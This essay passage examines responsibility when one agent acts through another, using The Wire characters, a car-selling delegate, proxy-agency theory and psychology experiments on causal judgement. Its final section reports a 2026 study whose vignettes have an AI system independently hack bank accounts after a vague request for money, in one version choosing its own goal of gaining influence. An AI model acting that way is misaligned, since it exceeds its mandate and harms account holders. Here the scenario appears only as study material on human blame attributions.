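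Stringer's position is very different from the father's. Feinberg holds that people are ordinarily liable for a harm if they did it or substantially contributed to it, they were at fault, and the faulty aspect of their conduct led to the harm. Stringer contributed to the death, he was at fault for trying to bring it about, and he would presumably have kept quiet if he hadn't been trying to, so he meets these conditions through his own conduct. Blomberg agrees with Feinberg that one person's bad attitudes can't make another person blameworthy, and bases each man's blame on his own ill will.

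### Why Omar is still the killer

None of this makes the killing Stringer's action. Blomberg leaves open whether the word "kill" allows for a second agent, since people do say that Stalin killed Trotsky, though Ramón Mercader wielded the ice axe. If it doesn't, Stringer did not kill Mouzone in Testimony, but he may still be to blame, because "I didn't do it" isn't always a valid excuse.

Gardner explains more exactly why "kill" doesn't apply to someone who acts through another person. To kill is, roughly, to cause a death other than by contributing to a killing by someone else. A parent who locks a toddler in the house for a month without food kills the child, but a parent who fails to stop somebody else from poisoning the child does not, however much blame that parent deserves. Many verbs work this way, including "torture", "enslave" and "destroy". Someone who pays a hitman therefore causes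 both a death and a killing, but is not the killer, because calling them the killer would rule out the hitman as a responsible agent.

Gardner thinks the verbs reflect a basic fact about responsibility, which is that I answer directly for my own actions, and for yours only insofar as I contribute to them. This seems to count against Blomberg, who holds that Stringer answers for the killing Omar commits in the same way he would for one he committed himself.

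But Gardner's distinction does not imply that contributing to a wrong is less serious than committing it. He distinguishes between who must comply with a moral reason and who should care whether that person complies. If I promise to submit a paper, only I can keep the promise, but other people may have just as much reason to see that I do. Only Omar can comply with his own reason not to kill Mouzone, but Stringer should care whether he does. Gardner thinks that, all else being equal, it shouldn't matter to me whether you or I will do the killing.

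He adds that all else is rarely equal, because people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's. That often excuses a bystander who fails to stop a crime, but it doesn't excuse Stringer, who could have prevented this one by saying nothing. So someone can accept that Stringer is an accomplice to the killing, not its author, and still think he deserves as much blame as a killer. Gardner's distinction does matter to what each man can plead. If grief had left Omar barely able to think, that might partly excuse Omar, but it would not excuse Stringer.

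### Is inherited responsibility second-class?

An opponent might accept that Stringer has some responsibility for the killing in Testimony, but insist that it is a lesser kind. In Lone Killer, bending his finger and killing Mouzone are parts or descriptions of one action. In Testimony, Stringer's action ended when he stopped talking. It caused the killing, which was a separate action by Omar. On this view, Stringer's responsibility for the killing derives from his responsibility for speaking.

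Alfred Mele, who devised the case of Diana and the zygote, makes a similar distinction within a single person's life. Don flips a switch to light up a room, knowing that the light will signal his accomplices to commit a crime. Signalling isn't a basic action, but Don is directly responsible for it. A drunk driver who kills pedestrians may have had too little control at the time to be directly responsible for killing them. In that case, the driver is responsible only in what Mele calls a "second-class way", because of an earlier decision to drink.

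Blomberg replies that the driver deserves less blame than a murderer because the driver was reckless or negligent, not because the responsibility is inherited. If the driver had got drunk in order to lose control and run people over, the responsibility would still be inherited from the drinking, but it would not be second-class. Stringer also intended the later killing. Mele has since told Blomberg that he did not intend "second-class" to mean less blameworthy.

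Blomberg also suggests why responsibility for an outcome can sound milder than responsibility for an action. If Mouzone had a bodyguard, Lamar, who fell asleep on duty, we might tell Lamar that Mouzone's death is his fault. If a man had shot Mouzone on purpose, we would instead say that he killed him. Calling someone responsible for an outcome therefore tends to suggest that they were careless, which Stringer wasn't.

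The reply is a good answer to the idea that inherited responsibility is always weaker. It doesn't remove the distinction between the two kinds of responsibility, and Blomberg doesn't try to. He says he has no substantive disagreement with someone who blames Stringer only for the outcome that Omar killed Mouzone, provided the blame is as great as in Lone Killer. The claim that Stringer is responsible for "another agent's action" therefore sounds bolder than it is. H. D. Lewis would still object to the wording, but Gardner could accept nearly all of the claim's moral content.

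Stringer's case still differs from the driver's in one way. Omar decides that Mouzone should die, whereas no other responsible person decides that the driver should run someone over. Blomberg uses a third case, Deception, to test whether Omar's being fully to blame would leave little or no blame for Stringer. In Deception, the beloved's death really was an accident, and Stringer fabricates evidence that Mouzone did it. Omar decides to kill Mouzone, with the same 80% chance of success. Many people would hold Stringer to blame for that killing. But Stringer can foresee Mouzone's death equally well whether he tells Omar the truth or a lie, and he wants it in both cases.

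Blomberg and many others deny that blame is a fixed amount to be divided among everyone involved, and they seem right. If ten people jointly plan a murder, each deserves more than a tenth of the blame that a lone murderer deserves. So even if the lie partly excuses Omar, it doesn't follow that Stringer deserves more blame. Compensation is different, because the victim's family has lost a certain amount, and whatever one wrongdoer pays, the others don't have to. That may be one reason people are tempted to divide blame in the same way. The lie also wrongs Omar, but this is an additional wrong by Stringer and doesn't explain why Mouzone's death should count for less when Stringer tells the truth.

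The law distinguishes Deception from Testimony more sharply than morality does, partly because of the autonomy doctrine. Blomberg reports that in Deception an American court could convict Stringer of instigating murder, and a German court could convict both men as perpetrators under a doctrine of "the perpetrator behind the perpetrator". He knows of no legal system that would convict Stringer in Testimony. He thinks this may be sensible policy, because courts can rarely establish what someone who told the truth foresaw, while a lie is evidence of ill will. But such evidence is relevant only to proving that Stringer is to blame.

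### When Omar does something Stringer did not foresee

Omar, unlike a bullet, can decide how Mouzone dies. If he kills Mouzone with great brutality, and Stringer had no reason to expect it, then Blomberg holds that the brutality does not manifest Stringer's ill will. Stringer is still to blame for the killing, but only Omar is to blame for its brutality. If Stringer knew that Omar would be brutal and wanted him to be, both are to blame for the brutality.

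Omar might also be more merciful than Stringer hoped, and kill Mouzone painlessly in his sleep. Blomberg thinks that the cruelty Stringer wanted then adds nothing to his blame for the killing, because the killing didn't involve it. Presumably we can still blame him for wanting it. The two men can therefore deserve different amounts of blame for the same killing, even though neither has an excuse.

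The same test applies to weapons. If a gunman expects an instant death but the victim suffers for hours because of a freak injury, the gunman neither intended nor foresaw the suffering. Omar has his own reasons and habits, so he determines many more of the details than a gun does, and Stringer will often have foreseen only roughly what would happen.

Stringer may have failed to foresee something he should have thought about. Suppose Omar also shoots a passer-by who has seen his face. Stringer did not intend this, so the principle of intended transmission doesn't apply. But if he knew Omar kills witnesses, he took a risk with other people's lives. Blomberg finds it plausible that people can be responsible for someone else's free wrongdoing through recklessness or negligence, though they are then less than fully to blame. An everyday case is publishing a convicted criminal's name and address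 online. Someone who does this to get the man attacked is in Stringer's position, while someone who doesn't care whether he is attacked is merely reckless.

One of Blomberg's examples of negligence, taken from the philosopher Holly Smith, involves a less guilty intermediary. A doctor fails to tell a colleague about new evidence that a standard treatment harms premature infants, and the colleague gives the treatment and harms a baby. Blomberg considers the doctor blameworthy for both the colleague's action and the harm. That seems right, but the colleague did not know the treatment was dangerous, so the case is more like that of the nurse with the mislabelled syringe than Omar's.

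Relations between the two agents can still matter, even though blame is equal in Testimony and Lone Killer. Stringer may be guilty of a further wrong in Testimony, because he has turned Omar into a murderer. It could also matter whether the two men were working together. Blomberg and Hindriks argue in *Collective Responsibility and Acting Together* that people who share an intention to do wrong are normally more to blame than people who bring about the same wrong by acting strategically on one another. In Testimony, Omar doesn't know that he is carrying out anyone's plan. If he and Stringer had planned the murder together, both would normally deserve more blame than they do, even though Omar would have made the same choice and Mouzone would still have been killed.

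Some philosophers go further and hold that Stringer can be responsible for Omar's action only if he authorised Omar to act for him. Blomberg disagrees, arguing that a gang leader who orders a killing is responsible because his authority lets him foresee that someone will obey. Stringer has no authority over Omar, but he knows him well enough to foresee what he will do.

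## When does a delegate's choice count as carrying out the principal's plan?

Stringer worked out what Omar would choose and relied on it. People who delegate usually can't do that, and often don't want to. Someone who asks a friend to sell a car doesn't know who will answer the advertisement, and may know less about cars than the friend does. The owner is asking for the friend's judgement as well as their time. A friend who rang up about every offer instead of deciding would not really be doing what the owner asked.

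The owner planned for the friend to decide the price, whereas A in Bad Shot did not plan for B to decide to fire. If the friend's decision weakened the owner's connection to the sale, then the more the friend used good judgement, the weaker that connection would be, which seems absurd. But the friend could also decide something the owner never meant to leave open. Whether a delegate's choice carries out the principal's plan or replaces it depends on the delegate's mandate, meaning what the principal has authorised the delegate to do, including the choices left to the delegate.

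### How much does a plan have to settle?

Selling a car is a non-basic action, so the owner does it intentionally only if events follow the owner's plan closely enough. How closely they must follow it depends on how much the plan specifies. Even a gunman who hits his target usually had no view about which rib the bullet would break.

We can think of a plan as dividing possible courses of events into those that would carry it out and those that would not, but it is hard to say where the division should fall. If the owner's plan were only to have money instead of a car, a theft followed by an insurance payment would carry it out. Hardly any sale would carry out a plan that specified the buyer, the hour and the wording of the contract.

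When people delegate, they can leave a question open by choosing who will answer it. The owner intends the friend to find a buyer and agree a price of at least 5,000 euros, so the friend's decision is a step in the owner's plan even though the owner doesn't know what it will be. The plan has to settle who decides, what about, and within what limits, and the delegate can fill in the rest after the principal has stopped contributing. The owner cares about the price and has asked the friend to settle it, whereas the gunman left the rib open because he didn't care about it.

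The owner will not have spelled out most of the limits. The request probably covers paying for an advertisement and letting strangers take a test drive, but it doesn't cover selling the bicycle in the boot. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, calls the mandate "proxy power" and treats whether a particular act conforms to it as a problem of interpretation.

Whether a delegate's choice carries out the principal's plan depends on how we interpret the instructions, not on whether the principal would have approved of the choice. If an owner asks a delegate to sell a car, the request doesn't cover buying a boat, even if the owner would have been delighted with one. It does cover selling the car to a particular neighbour if the owner set no limits on who could buy it, even if the owner would have hated to see that neighbour get it.

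### Three ways to dispose of a car

Suppose the friend sells the car honestly for 5,200 euros. In a second version, the friend gets the same price by telling the buyer that the car has half its real mileage. In a third, the friend swaps the car for a boat. The owner did not expect the lie or the swap.

| | Did the owner do it intentionally? | Did the owner cause it? | Does the owner answer for it? |
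|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sale for 5,200 | Sold the car, but did not choose this buyer or price | Yes | Yes |
| Sale by lying | Sold the car, but did not deceive the buyer | Yes | Should put it right, but is not to blame for the lie |
| Swap for a boat | No | Yes | Only for any carelessness in choosing or instructing the friend |

The owner's request helped cause all three results, because the friend would not otherwise have offered the car to anyone. The mandate therefore does not affect whether the request counts as a cause.

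The delegate's choice does affect what we can say the owner did intentionally. After the honest sale, the owner can truthfully say "I sold my car", but did not intentionally accept 5,200 euros from this buyer. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, makes the same distinction about an investor who gives an attorney the power to manage investments. The investor buys and sells shares through the attorney, and intentionally handles the investments this way, but does not intentionally make the particular trades. Similarly, a club that leaves hiring to its president intentionally hires staff, but its members need not share an intention to hire John Smith in particular.

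The lie is a harder case because the sale matched the owner's plan in its result and price but not in its method. Garcia-Godinez discusses a company that authorises a spokesperson to announce a new policy but doesn't specify the words, and the spokesperson uses inaccurate or insulting language. We can say that the company announced the policy, but perhaps not that it said what the spokesperson said. Similarly, the owner sold the car and the friend deceived the buyer, although there was only one transaction.

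Whether the owner is responsible for the lie depends on whether responsibility means blame or a duty to repair the damage, which Garcia-Godinez treats separately. An owner who had no reason to expect a lie does not seem to deserve blame for it. But the owner has the buyer's money, and can hardly keep it just because somebody else told the lie. Garcia-Godinez's general rule is less favourable to the buyer. Under it, the principal owes outsiders compensation for what the delegate did within the mandate, and a delegate who oversteps the mandate owes the principal compensation. He adds that the principal may be liable for poor supervision. The rule seems incomplete, because it leaves a buyer without a remedy against a principal who supervised carefully and profited anyway.

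### How one person's signature can be another person's sale

Ludwig explains how an owner can sell a car through a delegate while asleep, using the simplest kind of spokesperson, whom a group chooses unanimously and gives a message to deliver. The spokesperson's words count as the group's announcement because the group authorised both the speaker and the message, and because the audience accepts the arrangement and can tell that the spokesperson is speaking in that role. The group makes the announcement, and the spokesperson "merely takes the last step". Similarly, a client still sells their house when an attorney signs the papers for them.

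A principal can announce or sell something through a delegate because announcing and selling depend partly on what people accept as an announcement or a sale, much as a piece of wood is a king only because two chess players treat it as one. Many other actions are different. Ludwig points out that you can't butter your bread by having somebody else butter it. Similarly, if a friend washes a car at the owner's request, the owner has intentionally got it washed but has not washed it. Gardner noticed the same restriction in "kill". So the kind of action matters, as well as the intermediary's choice. A friend who decides when and how to wash the car has no more freedom than one who decides when and how to sell it, but only the sale is also the owner's action.

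A delegate may in turn delegate the job. If the owner lets the friend pass it to a dealer, the dealer's sale is also the owner's sale. Ludwig thinks that as such chains grow, principals become causally more distant and intend fewer of the details, but remain agents of what the last proxy does in that role. According to Garcia-Godinez, the mandate determines, at least implicitly, whether the friend may bring in a dealer.

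Garcia-Godinez also limits acting by proxy to what principals have the standing to do themselves. I can't authorise an estate agent to sell a house I don't own, or anyone to commit murder. If Brian kills Scott on my orders, Garcia-Godinez thinks it is only loose talk to say that I killed Scott by proxy. A mafia boss may "authorise" a hitman, but this doesn't count outside the gang, just as buying a country in a board game doesn't count once the game is over.

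That is a sensible limit on who can commit whom to a contract or an announcement, but it doesn't settle whose plan Brian carried out. He did what I told him to do because I told him to, and my lack of legitimate authority doesn't make the result less intended. Similarly, nobody can authorise fraud, but an owner who tells the friend to lie about the mileage has intentionally caused the buyer to be deceived. For plans, then, a mandate is what the principal has told or trusted the delegate to do, whether or not the principal had any right to.

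### Acting for someone else's purposes

According to Lusson's *Vicarious Actions and Social Teleology* (2021), someone acts vicariously when they act in response to a demand from another person who knew the demand was likely to succeed. We can then explain the action by the purposes and reasons of the person who made the demand, as well as those of the person who acted. If somebody asks why the friend is photographing the car, a true answer may be that the owner needs money for a deposit on a flat, even if the friend has never heard about the flat. The definition does not rely on legitimate authority, so an order to kill can meet it as easily as a request to sell. Stringer's conversation with Omar does not meet it, because Stringer gave Omar information and demanded nothing.

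But a principal's purposes can explain actions that the mandate doesn't cover. The friend lied about the mileage to get the owner's price, so the lie also served the owner's purpose. That doesn't mean the owner deceived the buyer. We still need a way to distinguish the methods the owner left to the friend from those the friend was not entitled to use.

Three philosophers have proposed closer links between the two agents, mainly to explain how one can be responsible for what the other does. As Blomberg describes their views, David Atenasio's link is that the first agent authorises the second to act on their behalf, Eric Wiland's is a kind of joint agency in which the second takes direction from the first, and Daniel Story's is that the second acts directly on the first one's intention. Blomberg denies that responsibility requires any of these links, but they may still help to explain when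 a delegate is carrying out a principal's plan. In some cases they lead to different answers.

Wiland argues in *Moral advice and joint agency* that people who only give directions can belong to a group that acts together. A conductor makes no sound and a basketball coach never touches the ball during a game, but it would be silly to exclude them from the orchestra or the team. On this view, the owner and the friend sell the car together.

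A conductor directs the musicians while they play, but the owner may finish giving instructions before the friend does anything. Wiland considers a similar problem about advice. A grandfather advises his young grandchild not to retire at 65, and the grandchild decides to follow the advice decades later, after the grandfather has died. It is hard to believe that they are doing anything together. Wiland is unsure what to say about such cases, and limits his conclusions to cases where the advice is to be followed more or less immediately and the adviser stays available to give more guidance. An owner who leaves instructions and goes trekking for a month without a phone falls outside that limit, although this is when a delegate is most useful.

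Story (2020), in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, copes better with absent principals. Building on Roth's *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments* (2004), he argues that one person can act directly on another's intention, much as people act on their own intentions. He thinks that an instruction normally passes on a decision somebody has already made, whereas philosophers have usually thought that it gives the recipient a reason to weigh against others. Suppose a chief executive tells a PR representative to announce, falsely, that profits are rising. The announcement is attributable to both of them. If the executive had died just after sending the instruction, days before the announcement, it would still be attributable to her, although it would be odd to say that the two were making it jointly.

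Story also explains why this differs from merely causing an intended outcome. When Claudius pours poison into King Hamlet's ear, nothing in his plans or beliefs guides what the poison does next. An intention passed to another person continues to guide events. If a buyer offers 4,800 euros for the car, the friend refuses because of the limit the owner set, even if the owner is asleep or on a mountain. The friend still makes choices, as the neuroscientists who pledged to help Plum would, but makes them to achieve what the owner wanted. Because the intention can be very general, the friend may have to work out most of the means.

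This suggests what goes wrong in the other two versions. When the friend agrees to take a boat, the owner's intention no longer guides the transaction. When the friend lies, that intention still guides the price but no longer limits the method.

Story's account is less convincing about delegates who assess the task for themselves before they start. He allows them to consider whether the principal is entitled to decide for them. But if they consider whether the act itself is a good idea, he thinks the instruction works more like advice, and people who give advice are not normally responsible for what others do with it. Suppose the friend wonders whether the owner is making a mistake, concludes that selling is sensible, and sells the car exactly as asked. The friend's conscientiousness hardly makes the sale less the owner's. An appeal to authorisation handles this case better, because the friend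 had the same authority however long they thought about it.

Authorisation has the opposite weakness, since someone can have authority without using it. Suppose the friend forgets the owner's request and later sells the car for 5,200 to spite the owner. The sale falls within the terms of the request, but the friend isn't carrying out the owner's plan.

A delegate seems to carry out the principal's plan when the choice falls within the mandate and the delegate makes it because of what the principal asked for. These requirements resemble the match and the causal link that Paul found in the causal theory of action. Here, though, the principal's intention takes effect through another person's decisions, and those decisions can be part of how it causes the outcome in the right way.

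### Being bound by an act without having performed it

The legal version of the mandate is the authority a principal gives an agent, and what the agent does within that authority normally binds the principal. Once the friend has agreed to sell for 5,200, the owner has to hand over the car, even without having met the buyer. In this case the owner has also sold the car, but being bound by an act and performing it do not always go together.

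An act can take legal effect in someone's name without being that person's act. Ludwig gives the example of a guardian whom a court appoints to manage a child's property. When the guardian sells some of it, the sale takes effect in the child's name, but we don't say that the child sold anything. The child did not authorise the guardian, so Ludwig denies that the guardian is the child's proxy.

In common-law countries, a principal may also have to honour a deal they privately forbade if they led the outsider to believe that the agent had authority to make it. If the owner told a buyer that the friend was handling everything, and the friend then agreed to a price of 4,500, the owner might be bound by a sale that the plan excluded. Garcia-Godinez describes a company that withdraws a spokesperson's authority to discuss prices. The spokesperson, unaware of the change, reveals the prices. Garcia-Godinez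 suggests that the company could deny liability because the spokesperson exceeded the amended authority. That defence would be weaker if the company had given the outsider every reason to trust the spokesperson.

Employers answer for their employees on a different basis. Under *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), an employer is liable for harm that an employee negligently causes at work. The employer didn't authorise the negligence, so this liability can't depend on the employee having followed the employer's plan. Garcia-Godinez concludes that the conduct is entirely the employee's and that the employer takes on only its consequences. In *Making Sense of Vicarious Responsibility* (2024), Glavaničová and Pascucci use "vicarious responsibility" more broadly, for cases in law and morality where one party is held responsible for another's actions. They recognise that only some of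 the legal examples are clearly vicarious liability, and that others may be rooted in the law of agency.

An employer's liability extends to acts within the scope of employment, which is wider than a mandate. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist on the way to a customer, the employer normally has to pay, even if it had ordered all its drivers to be careful. The employer normally doesn't have to pay if the driver hits the cyclist while using the van without permission to move a cousin's furniture, because that trip isn't part of the job. Courts ask how closely the act was connected with the job. This is a reasonable way to decide who should bear the costs of running a business, but an employer's liability is not evidence that the driver's act was also the employer's.

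A person can also carry out a plan through someone whose acts could never legally bind them. If I order Brian to kill Scott, the order gives him no legal authority, but he still does what I planned when he follows it.

### Choices at the edge of the mandate

The friend who accepted 5,200 euros and the friend who accepted a boat chose equally freely, and both knew what they were doing, but only the first choice left the owner able to say "I did that". The freedom of the choice can't explain this difference, so we have to ask whether the friend used the discretion the owner had given or acted against its limits. In some cases it is hard to tell which a delegate is doing.

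A delegate can follow the words of a mandate but defeat its purpose. Suppose the friend turns down 6,000 euros from a stranger to sell the car to a cousin for 5,200. The price is above the limit, so the owner has still sold the car, but the friend did the cousin a favour at the owner's expense. Garcia-Godinez thinks a proxy has no general duty to act in the principal's best interests. He contrasts this with a textbook definition of legal agency as a fiduciary relationship, which requires the agent to be loyal to the principal. The friend exceeded the mandate if loyalty was an unspoken part of it; otherwise, the friend used their discretion badly but stayed within the mandate.

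The opposite happens when a delegate ignores the wording of the instructions and does better than the principal hoped. The boat might be worth 9,000 euros, and the owner might be delighted. By accepting the swap afterwards, the owner can take on its legal consequences and perhaps some responsibility for it. But this doesn't mean that the owner's plan guided the friend when the friend agreed to the swap.

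Sometimes the stated mandate is not the real one. An owner might demand at least 5,000 euros for a car worth 3,000, choose a friend who is known for lying about mileage, and ask not to hear the details. The owner has never told the friend to lie, but the plan is unlikely to work without a lie. If the owner is counting on one, the lie is part of the plan, and the owner has intentionally caused the buyer to be deceived. If the owner merely suspects that the friend will lie and doesn't care, the owner is better described as reckless. Similarly, Garcia-Godinez holds that a seller and an estate agent are both to blame when they sell a house with a defect that both know about, or ought to.

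The hardest cases are those in which circumstances change and the delegate can't ask the principal what to do. Story says that an employee who comes across someone in urgent need while delivering a package should abandon the delivery and help. Few employers would call that disobedience. But suppose the car's engine starts to leak oil while the owner is trekking, and the friend sells quickly for 4,700 before the damage gets worse. The owner set a clear limit, and the friend broke it to serve its purpose. A delegate who used no judgement would not have noticed the conflict between the limit and its purpose, so principals who choose delegates for their judgement should expect more such cases.

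## What do people judge when an intermediary makes its own choice?

Most of the verdicts so far (on Bad Shot, Omar and the friend who sells a car) come from philosophers and judges. Psychologists have asked larger numbers of people about similar cases, and their results test Hart and Honoré's claim that people looking for a cause ordinarily stop at a free and deliberate act.

### Replacing a mechanism with a person

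Nagel and Stephan (2015), in *Mediators or Alternative Explanations*, tested how people judge a cause when its effect passes through a person instead of a mechanism. In their first experiment, 139 people in the UK saw the sports grades of ten pupils, with either the boys or the girls getting the high grades. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how appropriate it was to say that a pupil's gender was crucial for the grade. They then learned how gender affected the grades. Half read that the successful pupils had developed stronger muscles or more flexible joints, and half read that the teacher liked pupils of that gender better. Everyone then repeated the rating.

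The rating for gender fell more when the link between gender and grades was the teacher's liking than when it was the pupils' bodies. Both groups gave similar estimates of how closely gender went with the grades, so they didn't think the teacher weakened the connection. They seem to have treated the teacher's liking as a rival explanation, even though they knew gender determined whom the teacher liked.

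But this teacher also marks unfairly, so the experiment couldn't show whether the choice or the unfairness made the difference. The second experiment, with 201 people, separated the two. Participants imagined watching a funfair swing where a red light sometimes comes on and sends a passenger away without a ride, apparently whenever the passenger is heavy. Each participant then read one of four explanations:

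- A scale built into the swing triggers the light.
- A conscientious operator switches it on for anyone he judges too heavy to ride safely.
- A spiteful operator switches it on because he dislikes heavy people and enjoys embarrassing them.
- A computer switches it on when the electricity supply is irregular, and the match with heavy passengers was a coincidence.

The rating for the passenger's weight fell no more with the conscientious operator than with the scale, but with the spiteful operator it fell about as much as when the match was a coincidence. Both operators choose freely and know what they are doing, so a theory that people stop tracing an outcome's causes when they reach a free and deliberate choice doesn't predict this difference.

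The evidence is fairly weak. The effects were small, and the overall test for a difference between the four conditions was not significant (p = 0.11), so the result depends on comparisons Nagel and Stephan planned in advance. A passenger's weight also differs from an agent with a plan, and people might think differently about someone who sets out to get the light switched on.

Spite may not be the crucial factor either. Nagel and Stephan point out that the link between gender and grades would probably vanish if almost any other teacher took over the class, whereas muscles would help pupils in any class. Similarly, any careful operator would turn away the same heavy passengers, but few would share the spiteful operator's tastes. People may therefore have been responding to how robust the connection was. Whether they were responding to spite or to robustness, the operator's choice alone explains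 very little.

People can give a remote cause a low rating even when there is no second agent. Nagel and Stephan describe a study by Johnson and Ahn in which Ned eats very spicy food, then drinks a lot of water, and then has to urinate. People rated each step as a strong cause of the next, but gave a much lower rating to the claim that the spicy food caused the urinating. If people rate Stringer's words as less of a cause than Omar's shot, this may be partly because they rate remote causes lower in many causal chains.

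### Who acted last, and who broke a rule

Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, had people rate the key events in sequences that ended badly. People rated intentional actions, and actions with foreseeable results, as more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional actions or physical events. They also tended to rate later events as more causal than earlier ones. An intermediary who acts on purpose should therefore get a high rating. But Stringer also acts intentionally and foresees the death, so on these findings only his earlier place in the chain should lower his causal rating.

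*The good, the bad, and the timely* (Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment on how much order matters when two people do the same thing. Each of the 2,022 participants read one version of a story about two colleagues, Alice and Zoe. If two people are logged in to their company's central computer at once, it sends an empty email to a nonexistent address, but nobody at the company knows this. When Alice and Zoe logged in at the same moment, 81.5% of participants said that both of them caused the email. When one logged in half an hour after the other, only about 40% chose both, and about 44% chose the later person alone.

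In other versions, Zoe broke a company rule by logging in during the morning. The rule existed to keep someone free to answer the phone and had nothing to do with emails. Still, when the two women logged in at the same time, 80.4% of people now said Zoe alone had caused the email. Even when Zoe logged in first and Alice's later login set off the email, 62.7% named Zoe as the only cause and 14.7% named Alice.

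Reuter and colleagues consider several explanations. People may see rule-breaking as abnormal and look for causes among abnormal events, or they may want to blame Zoe and adjust their causal judgement to match. They may also have assumed that Zoe's morning login was unusual, and therefore that it was what changed on the day the email went out. Under any of these explanations, people's answers depended heavily on whether Zoe had broken a rule, which made no difference to how the email came about.

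Alice is not an intermediary in the sense used here, because Zoe's login didn't lead her to log in. The case is closer to Hart and Honoré's forest fire, where B comes across the flames, than to a case in which A hires B. But it shows that people will name an earlier agent instead of the last one to act. A rule against the first agent's conduct can apparently lead them to do this even when no instruction or plan connects the two agents.

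### Are people judging causation at all?

If a rule about answering phones can change who people say caused an email, they may not be using the word "caused" only for causation. In *Actual causation and compositionality*, Livengood and Sytsma (2020) raised this problem for a principle that many theories of causation accept. The principle is that if one event causes another through intermediate steps, each step is an effect of the first event and a cause of the last. When someone topples a row of dominoes, for example, each falling domino is a cause of the last one's fall.

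In their best-known case, Amy wants to kill her daughter. She puts poison in the child's cup and leaves on a business trip. The babysitter, Courtney, doesn't know about the poison and serves the girl juice in the cup. Participants agreed that Amy caused the girl's death. They disagreed that Courtney did, with an average rating of 2.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, even though the poison reached the girl only because Courtney served the juice.

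Courtney is an innocent agent, like the nurse with the mislabelled syringe, so the law would also attribute the outcome to Amy rather than to her. But participants treated lifeless objects in the same way. In another case, Trent shoots his father with a revolver. The 51 participants tended to agree that Trent caused the death, and they were divided about whether the bullet did. They tended to deny that the hammer or the gunpowder caused it, even though everyone knows a revolver can't work without its hammer.

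Livengood and Sytsma conclude that ordinary causal judgements don't always obey the principle. They think this is because the ordinary concept of causation is partly evaluative, not because participants were confused. To say that someone caused a death is then partly to say who is responsible for it. They also hold that theories of causation should agree with what ordinary people say about everyday cases.

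Bauer and Kornmesser (2023), in *Poisoned Babies, Shot Fathers, and Ruined Experiments*, reply that the questions led people to talk about responsibility. They make three objections:

- "Cause" is ambiguous, and people often take "Courtney caused the death" to mean that Courtney is to blame for it.
- Courtney herself is not a link in the chain. The link is her serving the juice, which is an effect of Amy's plan in a way that Courtney is not.
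- Every question was about the terrible outcome at the end of the chain, which encourages people to look for a culprit.

Livengood and Sytsma had already reworded the statement to say that Courtney's action of giving the girl the juice caused the death. Average agreement rose from 2.06 to 3.36, still below the midpoint of 4. Bauer and Kornmesser made more changes in 16 studies. They asked about events and about the steps in the middle of the chain, and they left out the names of the people involved. In some studies they asked whether one event would have happened without another, instead of using the word "cause". With these changes, they found strong support for the principle.

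The last change doesn't settle the matter, because a death can depend on something we wouldn't call its cause. But the rise from 2.06 to 3.36 is hard to explain if people had a fixed view about whether serving the juice was a cause. The two sides disagree about whether responsibility is part of the concept of causation or only part of how people use the word, but on either view a rating for "X caused it" partly measures how far people think X should answer for it. A low rating therefore can't show by itself that people think the causal chain has broken.

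### When an AI system robs a bank

Courtney does not know what she is doing, and Nagel and Stephan's participants rated traits rather than people. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five studies of causal chains that include both a person and an AI system. The participants, from the UK and the US, all read a story about the hacking of hundreds of bank accounts. The AI system does the hacking in every study except the third, where a person does it. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much it was to blame and how able it was to foresee them. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party's contribution.

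In the first study, 50 people read that a user named Henry Brown asked an AI system to "generate money quickly", and that the system decided by itself to hack the bank. On average, they gave the AI system a causal rating of 80.4 and a blame rating of 78.4, and gave Henry 42.2 and 45. Of their explanations for these ratings, 26% mentioned intention or foreseeability, 20% mentioned autonomy, and 18% mentioned that a norm was broken.

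The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much Henry decided. All three versions mentioned that he wanted money for a political campaign.

| What Henry did | Cause: Henry | Cause: AI | Blame: Henry | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to make money by hacking the bank | 82 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Asked the AI to make money quickly | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Told the AI about his plans but asked for nothing | 48 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

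Henry's causal rating fell by about 31 points when the AI system chose the means, roughly as Hart and Honoré would lead us to expect, but it stayed well above zero. It hardly changed when the system also chose the goal, having concluded that money would bring it influence. The system was far more independent in this last version, yet the differences from the previous version were not significant for either party.

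If autonomy explained the change in ratings, they should have changed at that last step too. Another explanation is that the wrongdoer changed only between the first version and the second. Henry gave an unlawful order in the first version, which also called him "a malicious user", and did nothing unlawful in the other two. Autonomy changed between the first two versions as well, so we can't tell from the study which change lowered Henry's rating.

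Henry's mandate also changed, from an order to hack the bank to a request for money, which doesn't obviously cover hacking. In the first version, the AI system still had to find the security flaws and work out how to get past the protections, but its choices were about how to do what Henry wanted. Participants nevertheless rated Henry well above the AI system. This fits the idea that a delegate's choices within the mandate do little to weaken the principal's connection to the outcome.

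We would learn more from a version in which Henry orders a theft but lets the AI system pick the bank and the method. If his rating stayed near 82, the unlawful order would explain the result better than the system's autonomy. We could also test this with the opposite case, in which the system chooses a lawful method that happens to ruin somebody.

In the third version Henry only talked about his political plans, yet his average blame rating was 49. Participants differed widely, with standard deviations of around 35 points, so an average near 50 doesn't mean that people thought he was half to blame. It may combine people who blamed him heavily with people who hardly blamed him at all.

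### Swapping the person and the machine

In the third study, which had 160 participants, an AI system gave the instruction and Henry hacked the bank himself. When the system told him to hack the bank, the causal ratings were 84.4 for Henry and 56.3 for the system. When it only told him to make money quickly, the ratings were 92.7 for Henry and 27.4 for the system.

Together with the second study's figures, these show that people rate the same role differently depending on whether a human or an AI system fills it. They rated a human who carried out an order to hack a bank at 84.4 and an AI system that did so at 62.2. They rated a human who asked for money and left the method open at 50.9 and an AI system that did so at 27.4.

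Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI system as less free than a person to depart from its instructions. They contrast their results with a 2024 experiment by Cheung and colleagues in which both parties were human, and participants generally treated the person who carried out the act, rather than the instigator, as its cause. But Carro and Lagnado didn't measure how much control people thought the AI system had. Participants may instead have been reluctant to hold software responsible, however free they thought it was.

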